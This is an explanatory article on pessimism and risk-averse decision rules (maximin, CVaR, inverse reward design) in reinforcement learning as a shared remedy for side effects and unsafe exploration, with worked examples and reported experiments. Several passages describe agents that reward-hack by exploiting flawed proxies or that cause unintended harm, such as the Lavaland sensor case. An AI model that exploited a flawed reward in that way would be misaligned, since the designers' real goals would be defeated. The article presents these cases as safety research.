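# Pessimism and risk aversion as a joint remedy for side effects and unsafe exploration

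## Two kinds of accident and one proposed remedy

Pessimism and risk aversion are ways of choosing under uncertainty that give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Researchers in AI safety have proposed both as a guard against two kinds of accident. A side effect is harm that a system does, while pursuing its objective, to something the objective leaves out. Unsafe exploration is harm that a system does by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. The two have different causes, and the standard lists of safety problems list them separately. Some researchers nevertheless think the same approach can address both. They propose that a system, when unsure, should judge its options by a bad but still plausible case, keep to what is familiar, or ask someone it can trust.

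### Learning from reward

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by acting and receiving a score. At each step the agent observes its situation, called the state, and picks an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the total reward it should earn on average, with later rewards often counting for less. Training is a search for a policy of high value. The designer writes the reward function, which assigns rewards to states and actions. The agent usually starts out not knowing the dynamics, which are how the world responds to its actions.

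*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments built at DeepMind, provides a small example. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. It loses one point for each step and gains fifty for reaching the goal. An untrained agent wanders, but after enough rounds it walks straight to the goal, because routes with wasted steps scored lower.

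The agent could not have learned this without taking some steps that went badly. Trying actions to learn what they do is called exploration, and the common methods for it are crude. One has the agent occasionally act at random. Another, R-max, has it assume that any action it knows little about gives the highest possible reward, which leads it towards actions it has not yet tried.

### The separation of 2016

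*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. Its running example is a fictional robot that cleans offices.

Suppose the robot knocks over a vase because the quickest route runs through it. The designer rewarded cleaning and never mentioned vases, so the reward function gives them no weight, and the robot will break one to save even a tiny amount of time. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would also need penalties for electrical sockets, walls, and everything else nobody thought to list. Amodei and colleagues note that such harm would occur "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", because the fault is in the reward function rather than in what the robot has learned. They also argue that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because people have already arranged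 their surroundings roughly to their liking, so a careless change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

Now suppose the robot is experimenting with ways to mop and puts the wet mop in an electrical outlet. The reward function may be perfectly good, but the robot is still learning and does something it would never do if its beliefs were correct. Such an error loses some points in a video game, but it can crash a robot helicopter. Amodei and colleagues added that exploring more intelligently may be worse than exploring at random, since following a bad plan coherently for a long time can do more damage than a few stray movements. Still, a little prior knowledge often makes exploration much safer. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book about tigers is safer than buying a tiger.

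Leike and colleagues turned the distinction into a formal test. Each of their environments has a reward the agent sees and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. They call it a specification problem when the two differ and a robustness problem when they coincide. Side effects fall under specification. In that environment, a box blocks the direct route to the goal, and an agent that pushes it straight down wedges it where nobody can get it out. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the direct route earns a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while a detour that pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both. The agent therefore gains two points of visible reward by wedging the box. Safe exploration falls under robustness. In that environment, the agent must cross an island without stepping into the water, and the visible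 reward already includes everything that matters. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits the same environments, still classifies safe exploration as a robustness problem.

The remedies that Amodei and colleagues collected for the two problems look quite different at first. The obvious remedy for side effects is to penalise the agent for changing its surroundings, and most of their discussion concerns why this is hard. If the penalty grows with the distance from the starting state, the agent will also resist changes that other people make and changes that would have happened anyway. If the penalty instead depends on the difference from a world in which the agent did nothing, someone has to define "doing nothing", and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not really passive. Designers could learn the penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot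 and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture alone. They could also penalise influence itself, so that the robot does not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But a standard measure of influence counts a button that cuts the power to a million houses as a single bit, and a penalty on influence might teach the robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later. Amodei and colleagues also suggested that the agent might model the interests of the people around it. Their last suggestion was reward uncertainty, in which the agent would hold a range of possible reward functions instead of one, with a prior under which random changes are more likely to be bad than good.

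Unsafe exploration already had a large literature. Designers can hard-code a response to danger, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, which works as long as they can list the dangers in advance. They can give the agent demonstrations or have it do most of its exploring in a simulator. They can confine it to a region where even the worst action is survivable, allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, or have a person check risky actions. They can also replace the usual objective of maximising expected reward with one that maximises worst-case performance, limits the probability of a very bad result, or penalises variance.

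The two lists overlap in at least two places. An agent that is unsure of its reward and expects most changes to be bad bases its decisions on the unfavourable possibilities, as does an agent that maximises its worst-case performance. Both lists also use a policy already known to be safe, one as a baseline for measuring impact and the other as a point from which exploration may not stray far. García and Fernández (2015) had divided the safety literature along similar lines in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and the joint remedy draws on both of their categories. The first is work that changes the quantity the agent optimises, and the second is work that uses outside knowledge or a measure of risk to change how the agent explores.

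### Heaven or Hell

An agent cannot always explore until it knows enough and then behave well. Osband and Van Roy (2016) gave a three-state example of this in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*. The agent starts with two actions. One leads to a state that gives the maximum reward of one at every step, and the other leads to a state that gives no reward. The agent can never leave either state. It knows all of this except which action is which, and the two possibilities are equally likely.

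The agent can only guess. Regret is the gap between what a reference policy would have achieved and what the agent achieved, and here the reference is the policy that picks correctly. Over T steps the agent's regret is zero if it guesses right and T if it guesses wrong, so its expected regret is T/2 under any algorithm. Designers of learning algorithms normally aim for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the loss per step shrinks towards zero. Here the expected loss stays at half a point per step. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the agent cannot neglect an untried action because it could lead to paradise, but cannot risk it either because it could lead to disaster.

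Pessimism does not solve this simple version of the problem. Both actions have the same worst case, so an agent that judges actions by their worst cases has no preference between them. Caution helps only when the agent has another option whose results it already knows, such as a familiar route, or has someone to ask.

Much of learning theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that permanent errors do not exist. One common version of this assumption is ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy leads to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, translate this as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually" and complain that authors present it as a harmless technicality, when most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration. They contrast this with a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who lifts it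 barely off the ground, puts it back down, and for a while stays low enough that switching off the motor would still end in a safe landing. The gridworlds make mistakes recoverable in a different way, by resetting the board after every round.

Some guarantees assume the problem away more subtly. Plaut and colleagues point out that these guarantees measure the agent only against what was still achievable from the state it had reached. By that standard, an agent that has entered Hell is doing as well as possible, because all its remaining actions are equally worthless. Plaut and colleagues divide the solutions that don't assume the problem away into prior knowledge of the dangers and outside help, which in their own work comes from a mentor who can show the agent what to do. The need for such solutions is general. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that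 to be sure of learning the best policy in an arbitrary environment, an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including the ones it cannot recover from.

### What the agent may be unsure of

An agent can be uncertain about the reward even when it can predict exactly what its actions will do. For example, it may know that rolling over some flowers will crush them, but not know whether anyone minds.

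An agent can be uncertain about the dynamics, in which case it knows which outcomes are good and bad but not which of them its action will cause.

And there is plain chance, which remains even for someone who knows the whole set-up, as with a fair die.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use an automated taxi to illustrate the difference between ignorance of the dynamics and chance. At the start of each day the taxi does not know which roads are busy, but it can reduce this ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) by driving around. The traffic lights are a matter of chance (aleatoric uncertainty), which driving around does not reduce. The route through the city centre is the fastest on average, but occasionally heavy traffic and a run of red lights coincide and the journey takes extremely long. The delay matters about as much to a passenger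 whichever of the two caused it.

A cautious agent that does not know the dynamics has to test a single plan against all its hypotheses. Checking that each hypothesis has some good plan of its own is too lenient, as Moldovan and Abbeel show with a small example. A robot can leave home for a place from which only one of two roads leads back, and it gives each road probability one half of being the way home. A way home exists under either hypothesis, but the trip is unsafe because the robot would not know which road to take.

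### Four rules for choosing

Write X for the total reward an option will bring, with possible amounts x₁, x₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The ordinary rule in reinforcement learning is to pick the option with the highest expected value:

$$E[X] = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

The survey chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this rule is risk-neutral. A sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 count as equal.

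Maximin picks the option whose worst case is best. When the uncertainty is about which hypothesis is true, the worst case ranges over hypotheses:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\nu \in M} \; V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here π is a policy, M is the set of hypotheses the agent still finds plausible, and V is the value of the policy if hypothesis ν is true. As with the two roads, the agent fixes a plan first and then looks at the hypothesis that is worst for it. The size of M matters a great deal, because if the agent counts enough hypotheses as plausible, every action has a terrible worst case. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) warns that the worst-case criterion can produce overly pessimistic policies.

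A milder rule subtracts from the mean some multiple k of the standard deviation σ, the usual measure of spread:

$$E[X] - k\,\sigma(X)$$

Scoring an option by its mean minus k standard deviations is easy to compute, but it penalizes good surprises as well as bad ones. Compare a sure 5 with an option that pays 6 nineteen times in twenty and 106 otherwise. The second option is better in every case, but its mean is 11 and its standard deviation is about 21.8, so with k = 1 it scores about −10.8 and loses to the sure 5, which scores 5.

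Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end. It is the average over the worst share α of cases, say the worst tenth. Rigter and colleagues define it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_\gamma(X)\,d\gamma$$

where VaR at level γ (value at risk) is the smallest amount z such that the probability of getting z or less is at least γ. With α = 1 this is the expected value. As α shrinks it approaches the worst case, so α works as a dial between the two rules above.

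CVaR is also related to maximin. It is the lowest expected value an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities, if it can multiply none of them by more than 1/α. Averaging over the worst tenth of cases is therefore equivalent to planning against an adversary that can make any outcome at most ten times as probable. Rigter and colleagues show that when the agent is also uncertain about the dynamics, the adversary can make both bad hypotheses and bad outcomes within each hypothesis more probable, but a single limit applies to the two changes combined.

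### Two paths

Suppose a robot can take either a familiar path worth 5 for certain or an unfamiliar one worth 8 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05.

The expected value of the unfamiliar path is 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.6, and its worst case is −20. The standard deviation is about 6.1, so the mean minus one standard deviation is about 0.5. The worst tenth of cases is half disasters and half good outcomes, so its average is (0.05 × −20 + 0.05 × 8) / 0.1 = −6. The adversary produces the same value because it may multiply the 5% chance of disaster by ten, to 50%, and an even chance of −20 or 8 is worth −6.

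| Rule | Familiar path | Unfamiliar path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 6.6 | Unfamiliar |
| Maximin | 5 | −20 | Familiar |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 5 | about 0.5 | Familiar |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 5 | −6 | Familiar |

(Textbooks often give a shorter definition of CVaR, the average of all outcomes at or below the value at risk. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains why it breaks down when outcomes come in lumps, and this example shows it. The value at risk at one tenth is 8, every outcome is at or below 8, and the shortcut returns 6.6, with all the caution gone.)

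The three cautious rules all choose the familiar path here, and their agreement is fairly robust. Any k above about 0.26 leads to that choice, as does any α below about 0.47. Maximin is more sensitive than it looks to which hypotheses count as plausible. If the robot stops counting a hypothesis as plausible once its probability falls below a tenth, the disaster drops out of M, the unfamiliar path has a worst case of 8, and maximin chooses that path instead.

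An agent that maximizes expected value would also pick the familiar path if the disaster were worse than −52 or its probability were above about 10.7%. An agent with accurate estimates of the probability and severity of a true catastrophe may therefore need no special rule. The case for pessimism is strongest where nobody trusts those estimates, as is usual for things the designer forgot and actions nobody has tried.

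The same robot could be in a garden, where the unfamiliar path is a short cut across a flower bed that the designer never mentioned when she wrote the reward function. The robot can predict exactly what its wheels will do to the flowers, but it doesn't know whether she cares about them. They are probably weeds, in which case the short cut is worth 8, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that she has spent years on them and the true value is −20. If the robot drives over the flowers, the damage is a side effect.

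In a winter version of the example, there are no flowers, and the designer's reward function leaves nothing out. It assigns −20 to a wrecked robot. There is a one in twenty chance that the short cut has ice under the snow, in which case the robot will slide into the pond and be wrecked. Taking the short cut to see what happens would be unsafe exploration.

The numbers are the same in both stories, so any rule that uses only amounts and probabilities must make the same choice in both. This is the simplest form of the joint claim. Ebtekar and Cohen put it in terms of novelty, which they call "a cue to both kinds of danger". Nobody has vetted the short cut, whether the problem is flowers or ice. Pessimism can protect the flowers only if the robot has at least one hypothesis on which they matter. Otherwise the short cut is worth 8 on every hypothesis it holds, and no degree of pessimism will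 keep it off the flower bed.

So far the robot has made a single choice using probabilities it was given. Suppose it now runs the errand every day. Its first winter crossing will show whether the ice is safe, but no number of trips across the flower bed will show whether the designer loves the flowers, because the reward she wrote is 8 either way. A robot that always takes the familiar path loses 3 points a day in the nineteen gardens out of twenty where the short cut is harmless, and it never finds this out. Are the two problems still alike once the agent has to learn, and how much reward does caution give up?

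## A robot that doubts its reward function: inverse reward design

A designer who never thought of flowers will not give the garden robot a hypothesis in which flowers matter. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for the robot to come up with such a hypothesis itself. Because the designer wrote the reward function with certain surroundings in mind, the robot should treat it as good evidence of what she wants in those surroundings but poor evidence of what she wants anywhere else.

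### Alice and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects Rob to meet grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart and writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. After deployment, Rob comes across lava. The perception system was not trained on lava and gives it a meaningless label. That label produces an arbitrary reward, so Rob may well drive straight into the lava.

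The function Alice wrote is a proxy reward, meaning a stand-in for the one she meant. It works well on the maps she had in mind. Those maps had no lava, so a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same driving, and Alice had no reason to choose one function over the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that Rob should consider both equally good guesses at what she meant. They compare this to the way people understand speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Rob likewise has to consider what else Alice could have written and whether it would have made any difference to her.

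### From the written reward to the intended one

The method describes each route by its features, such as the number of dirt cells and grass cells it crosses. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of these features. Write w* for the weights Alice really has in mind, w̃ for the ones she wrote down, and φ̃ for the average features a robot collects when it optimises w̃ in the training environment M̃. The probability that she writes w̃ is then

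$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\kappa\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$$

The exponent is κ times the true reward that the proxy earns in training, where κ is Alice's assumed competence at writing reward functions. At κ = 0 she picks one at random, and as κ grows she becomes increasingly likely to pick one that works well on her maps.

Rob knows w̃ and wants to find w*, so it turns the formula round with Bayes' rule:

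$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\kappa\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the prior, the probability Rob gave to w before seeing what Alice wrote. The result is the posterior, the probability Rob gives to w afterwards. Z(w) adds up the exponential term for every proxy Alice could have written.

A small example shows what Z does. Suppose the training map has only two routes, a detour on dirt and a shortcut over grass, and Alice can write only two proxies, one for each route. She writes the one that sends Rob along the dirt. On the first hypothesis, she dislikes grass, so the dirt route is worth 5 to her and the grass route 2. On the second, she doesn't mind grass, so the dirt route is worth 5 and the grass route 7. With κ = 1, the probability that she writes this proxy is e⁵/(e⁵ + e²), or about 0.95, on the first hypothesis, and e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁷), or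 about 0.12, on the second. If Rob initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, it now gives the first a probability of about 0.89.

The numerator is e⁵ under both hypotheses, so the whole difference comes from Z. The dirt route is just as good if Alice doesn't mind grass, but in that case she passed up a better option, which is the evidence against that hypothesis.

We can split the first hypothesis into two versions, one in which lava is harmless and one in which it is ruinous. The training map has no lava, so both versions give every route the same value and assign the same probability to the reward function Alice wrote. Rob's odds between them therefore don't change. Rob can't learn from this inference that lava is dangerous, so any suspicion of it has to come from the prior. The inference only prevents Rob from concluding that lava is safe because Alice gave it no penalty.

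With two proxies Z is easy to compute, but in general Alice could have written any of infinitely many. Each of them also requires Rob to solve a planning problem, because Rob has to work out how a robot with that proxy would have driven. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a finite sample of proxies, plans for each one and adds up the results. (It helped in practice to include the candidate w itself in the sum.) The second replaces the sum over proxies with one over routes ξ:

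$$Z(w) \approx \left(\int \exp\left(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right) d\xi\right)^{\kappa}$$

This turns the task into inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. Rob works out how it would have driven in training, treats that driving as κ demonstrations by an expert, and infers the expert's reward function. The more competent Rob assumes Alice is, the larger it makes κ.

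### Why averaging is not enough

Rob now has a whole distribution over reward functions and still has to choose a route. The obvious approach is to maximise the average reward. But the reward is a weighted sum, so the average reward of a route is just its reward under the average weights:

$$E[w^{\top}\phi(\xi)] = E[w]^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

If a lava cell is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average weight is zero, and Rob drives over it as if certain that lava made no difference. A more pessimistic prior would lower the average and might keep Rob away, but Rob's degree of uncertainty would still not affect the route.

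Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and had the robot plan for the worst of them. They did this in two ways. In the first, the robot finds the worst weight vector for the route as a whole:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

In the second, it finds the worst weight vector separately for each state s along the route:

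$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{s \in \xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(s)$$

Suppose Rob also comes across ice, which Alice forgot as well. The sample has two weight vectors. One gives lava −10 and ice +8, and the other gives lava +8 and ice −10. A route over one cell of each scores −2 under both, so the worst case for the whole route is −2. If Rob instead takes the worst case at each step, the lava and the ice each score −10, for a total of −20. If a familiar detour scores −5, Rob will cross the lava and the ice when judging whole routes, but take the detour when judging each step separately.

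The step-by-step rule was substantially more robust in the comparison that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran, although it looks unreasonable in this example, where neither weight vector makes both terrains bad. They suspect this is because the robot has only a sample of the posterior. The whole-route rule needs a single sampled weight vector that makes every unfamiliar terrain bad, while the step-by-step rule needs only one for each terrain. If there are ten unfamiliar terrains and each is bad with probability one half, independently of the others, only one weight vector in 1,024 will make all ten bad. A sample of a hundred will probably contain no such vector, but about half the sample will make any given terrain bad.

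### The reference-point problem

Maximin has another difficulty, which expected value does not share. Suppose Rob has two actions and two candidate reward functions, A and B.

| | Under A | Under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Action 1, measured from action 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Action 2, measured from action 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin picks action 1 on the original numbers, but picks action 2 if Rob measures everything relative to action 2. Action 1 is still better by two points under A and worse by two points under B. An agent that maximises expected value and finds A and B equally likely is indifferent between the actions both times. If Rob measures from action 1 instead, maximin picks action 1 again. The reference option has a worst case of zero, so another option can beat it only by being better under every candidate reward function.

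The evidence does not determine where zero should be. If Alice shifted all her features by a constant, the robot would drive as before, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the posterior would not change either. Someone therefore has to choose the reference point, which determines what the robot falls back on when it is in doubt.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests three baselines. The first gives the starting state the same value under every candidate reward function, so a very unsure robot tries to stay where it is. The second uses the average features from training, φ̃, so the robot tries to meet the same mix of terrain it would have met there. The third subtracts the logarithm of the integral over routes given above, which roughly measures the total reward the map offers, so the robot looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

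The training features worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to their training and test maps being so similar that the robot could usually find a route much like those in training. They expected the best reference point to depend on the situation. The starting state, for instance, is a poor one for the robot Amodei and colleagues imagined, which stops while carrying a heavy box.

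### What happened in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared robots that treated the proxy reward as uncertain with one that optimized it as written.

In two simple versions, the robot's features identified the terrain directly. The first was the side-effect case, in which the training maps gave no information about the lava feature. The second was a case of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. Here the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one read lava as target and the other read it as grass. A literal robot that relies on the first sensor drives to the lava to collect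 its reward. The cautious robot cannot tell which sensor Alice meant it to trust, so it heads for terrain that both sensors read as target.

Two harder versions had no lava feature. Each type of terrain produced noisy 50-dimensional readings, and the robot saw only those readings. Alice's proxy reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fitted it to the raw readings with a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three terrains she knew about. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise those three terrains and assigned the rewards to its output.

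The robots that doubted the proxy entered lava less often than the one that took it literally. With raw observations, the results were close to those of the simple versions. Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier had to give every lava cell a label, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target. The inference was also harder, because the robot had to use linear weights to explain behaviour that a planner had produced from classified terrain.

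This is encouraging for such a simple method, especially since the same procedure handled both side effects and reward hacking. But the test rather favoured caution. Lava was the only surprise on the maps, and it was always bad. The measure counted only entries into lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also chosen their planner through a preliminary comparison on the two simple versions.

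### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that a robot that avoids whatever its designer failed to foresee will avoid an unexpected giant pot of gold as well as lava. Nothing in the training maps distinguishes the two, because Alice's reward function provides no evidence about the features of either.

The protection against lava also fails unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. "Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that represents terrain by its red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of those three values expresses what Alice wants, so the robot would be choosing the worst case from a set of reward functions that doesn't include the true one.

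"Inverse Reward Design" adds that its model of Alice assumes fairly simple, independent mistakes, while real designers may make systematic ones. No real designers took part in the experiment.

They suggested handling the gold problem by having the robot ask questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed a version of inverse reward design that does this. The robot chooses sets of reward functions for the designer to compare, picking the comparisons it expects to learn the most from, and the designer says which function in each set is best. The robot can learn even from a choice between two bad reward functions. This method substantially outperformed plain inverse reward design in test environments.

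Those questions all concerned a single training environment, and the robot took no special precautions while it was still learning. Liampas (2023) tried to fix both problems in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. His robot collects the environments it meets after deployment into batches. It asks one or more questions per batch, and the designer answers each question separately for every environment. The updated posterior carries over to the next batch, and the robot uses a cautious planner in the meantime.

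On 12-by-12 grids, the robot recovered the true reward function after 10 to 30 updates of its posterior, depending on the size and number of the batches. When Liampas reran the single-environment method, it came close after about 50 updates but never fully recovered the function. When he introduced new features with each batch, as happened to Rob with lava, the robot needed about 40 updates.

The results for caution were more mixed. Liampas compared planners that took the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards at each step with planners that subtracted a multiple of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) from the average. The best planner used a multiple of one. Even this planner kept to very safe routes and gave up a lot of reward while the robot was still unsure. The loss shrank abruptly at about the point where a planner with no caution had also become optimal. Caution therefore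 made the robot's rewards more predictable during the learning period, but the period ended because of the questions.

Liampas calls the tendency to pass up good and reasonably safe options "blindness to success". He also notes that if the penalty on variance is large enough, a robot might choose an action that is certain to be harmful over a promising one whose value is uncertain.

The designer in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward function. With three questions about each of the ten environments in a batch, a human designer would have to give thirty answers per batch. When Liampas tried a single answer to each question for the whole batch, the robot never settled on a reward function.

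### Choosing how cautious to be

Asking takes time, and someone still has to decide how the robot should behave until the answers arrive. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, thought the Lavaland robot was too cautious. An autonomous car that sees an unknown object in the road should slow down or change lanes. A robot vacuum cleaner that sees an unknown pattern on the floor risks much less harm, so avoiding a patch of red flooring in case it is lava makes little sense.

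Their planner mixes the average over the posterior with conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \lambda\, E[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

R is the uncertain reward function and ψ is how well policy π does under it. At λ = 1 the robot ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the bad cases. In the garden example, crossing the flowers scores 6.6 on average and −6 over the worst tenth of cases, while the familiar path scores 5, so the robot stays off the flowers unless λ is above about 0.87. The posterior over R can come from demonstrations or from inverse reward design.

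In one test, the agent had to decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. The cost of leaving an old machine alone was low on average but had a small chance of being very high. At λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. At λ = 0, it always replaced the parts when the machine was in its oldest state, and sometimes in the two states before that. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved results in the bad cases while making the average result slightly worse.

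In the other test, the agent saw a demonstrator cross a grid on white cells and avoid red ones. This showed that red was probably worse than white, but not by how much. Brown and colleagues tried two versions of ψ. When ψ was the policy's total reward, even the most cautious agent took a short cut through a red cell, because the longer route crossed many white cells, and under some plausible reward functions those were nearly as bad as red ones. When ψ was the policy's total reward minus what the demonstrator would have received, the most cautious agent avoided red completely. This is the reference-point problem again, because white cells became the safe default only because the demonstrator had used them.

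*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a follow-up to this work, explains that an agent that uses a demonstrator as its baseline imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure of the reward, but can do better where it is confident that something is good or bad. For example, if the demonstrator picked up some gold, the agent could learn to look for more.

Some evidence also comes from real vehicles. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) learned the cost of different terrain, along with its uncertainty, from expert driving. Varying the vehicle's tolerance for risk noticeably changed how it drove, particularly around slopes and tall grass.

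Brown and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety. It protects only against the uncertainty it represents, and people may not find the result intuitively safe.

### Results from 2026

The earlier methods were slow because most had to solve many planning problems to obtain a posterior. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by inferring the rewards from estimates of how good each action is. Their method, QVIRL, learns from demonstrations and can handle raw pixels from Atari games. They measured how much caution helped on 100 random grids of 64 cells, where the agent saw five demonstrations of five steps each.

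The table compares agents that planned for the average reward with agents that planned for the worst tenth of the posterior. The posteriors came from a slow but accurate sampling method, QVIRL, and AVRIL, an older fast method. A score of 0 matches random behaviour under the true reward, and 100 is the best possible. The last two columns score every policy against the sampling method's posterior.

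| Posterior | Planned for | True reward | Average over posterior | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Sampling | Worst tenth | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Worst tenth | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | Worst tenth | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| None (true reward known) | True reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

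With the two good posteriors, caution improved the worst tenth by about one or two points, which is less than the standard errors. It reduced average reward by about 4 points with sampling and 17 with QVIRL. With AVRIL, caution greatly improved the policy, from worse than random to mediocre. AVRIL is badly overconfident, and its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states. This fits the idea that caution is most useful when the agent's probabilities are poor, but one bad method on one kind of map is weak evidence.

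The bottom row quantifies the pot-of-gold objection. The policy that was actually best scores −4.1 in the worst tenth of cases, far below the cautious policies. Bajgar and colleagues explain that the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the cells, and the best policy does nothing to avoid the rest.

All these methods need a prior over reward functions. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do without one. They start from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably, and assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations this policy meets. The agent then plans for the worst of all the reward functions that fit. If the true reward is among them, and the new policy π does nothing that the reference policy never does, its true improvement over the reference policy is at least

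$$r\,E_\pi[\tilde{R}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E_\pi[\tilde{R}]^2}$$

R̃ is the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy in the situations it encounters and the actions it takes. If the new policy scores 1 on the proxy and χ² is 4, then with r = 0.9 the bound is about 0.15, so the new policy is certainly an improvement. With r = 0.4 the bound is about −1.2, and the agent would do better to keep the reference policy. Every candidate reward gives the reference policy the same average, so the reference policy has the same role here as the training features in Lavaland.

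Liu and colleagues tested this on simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose monitoring and tomato watering, and on a language-model task. Their policies had better worst-case scores than an earlier method that stays close to the reference policy but relies on a single proxy, and remained competitive on the true reward. In the language-model task, their policies also beat an ensemble of reward models in the worst case. However, a designer would have to guess r, which they found by trying several values.

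They also worried that so many candidates would make the agent too cautious, so a second version considers only weighted sums of known features. Its advantage shrank when they scored it on features missing in training, a familiar problem in which the true reward is not among the candidates.

The correlation places no limit on the reward of actions that the reference policy never takes, so their worst case is arbitrarily bad, and in theory the agent should never try them. In practice, the agents estimated novelty with a neural network, and some still took such actions. Liu and colleagues reported how often this happened but left those runs, which would include a robot driving into lava, out of the worst-case scores.

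## A Bayesian agent that plans for the worst plausible world and defers to a mentor

The Lavaland robot was uncertain about its reward function but could predict exactly where each move would take it. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's (2020) *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* can be uncertain about both. Each of its hypotheses is a world-model, which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow from any sequence of actions. The agent can therefore represent flowers that the designer loves and ice under the snow in the same way, as possible worlds in which the short cut leads to little reward.

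Cohen and Hutter wanted a method that works even when nobody can list the bad outcomes in advance. In a simple environment, a weak agent could avoid them by taking only actions it has seen a mentor take in the same state. But in a complex environment, an agent rarely encounters exactly the same state twice, and an action that was safe last year may not be safe now. Earlier planners that guard against errors in their model of the dynamics rely on the agent already knowing roughly how the world responds everywhere, which it could learn only by visiting the failures it should avoid.

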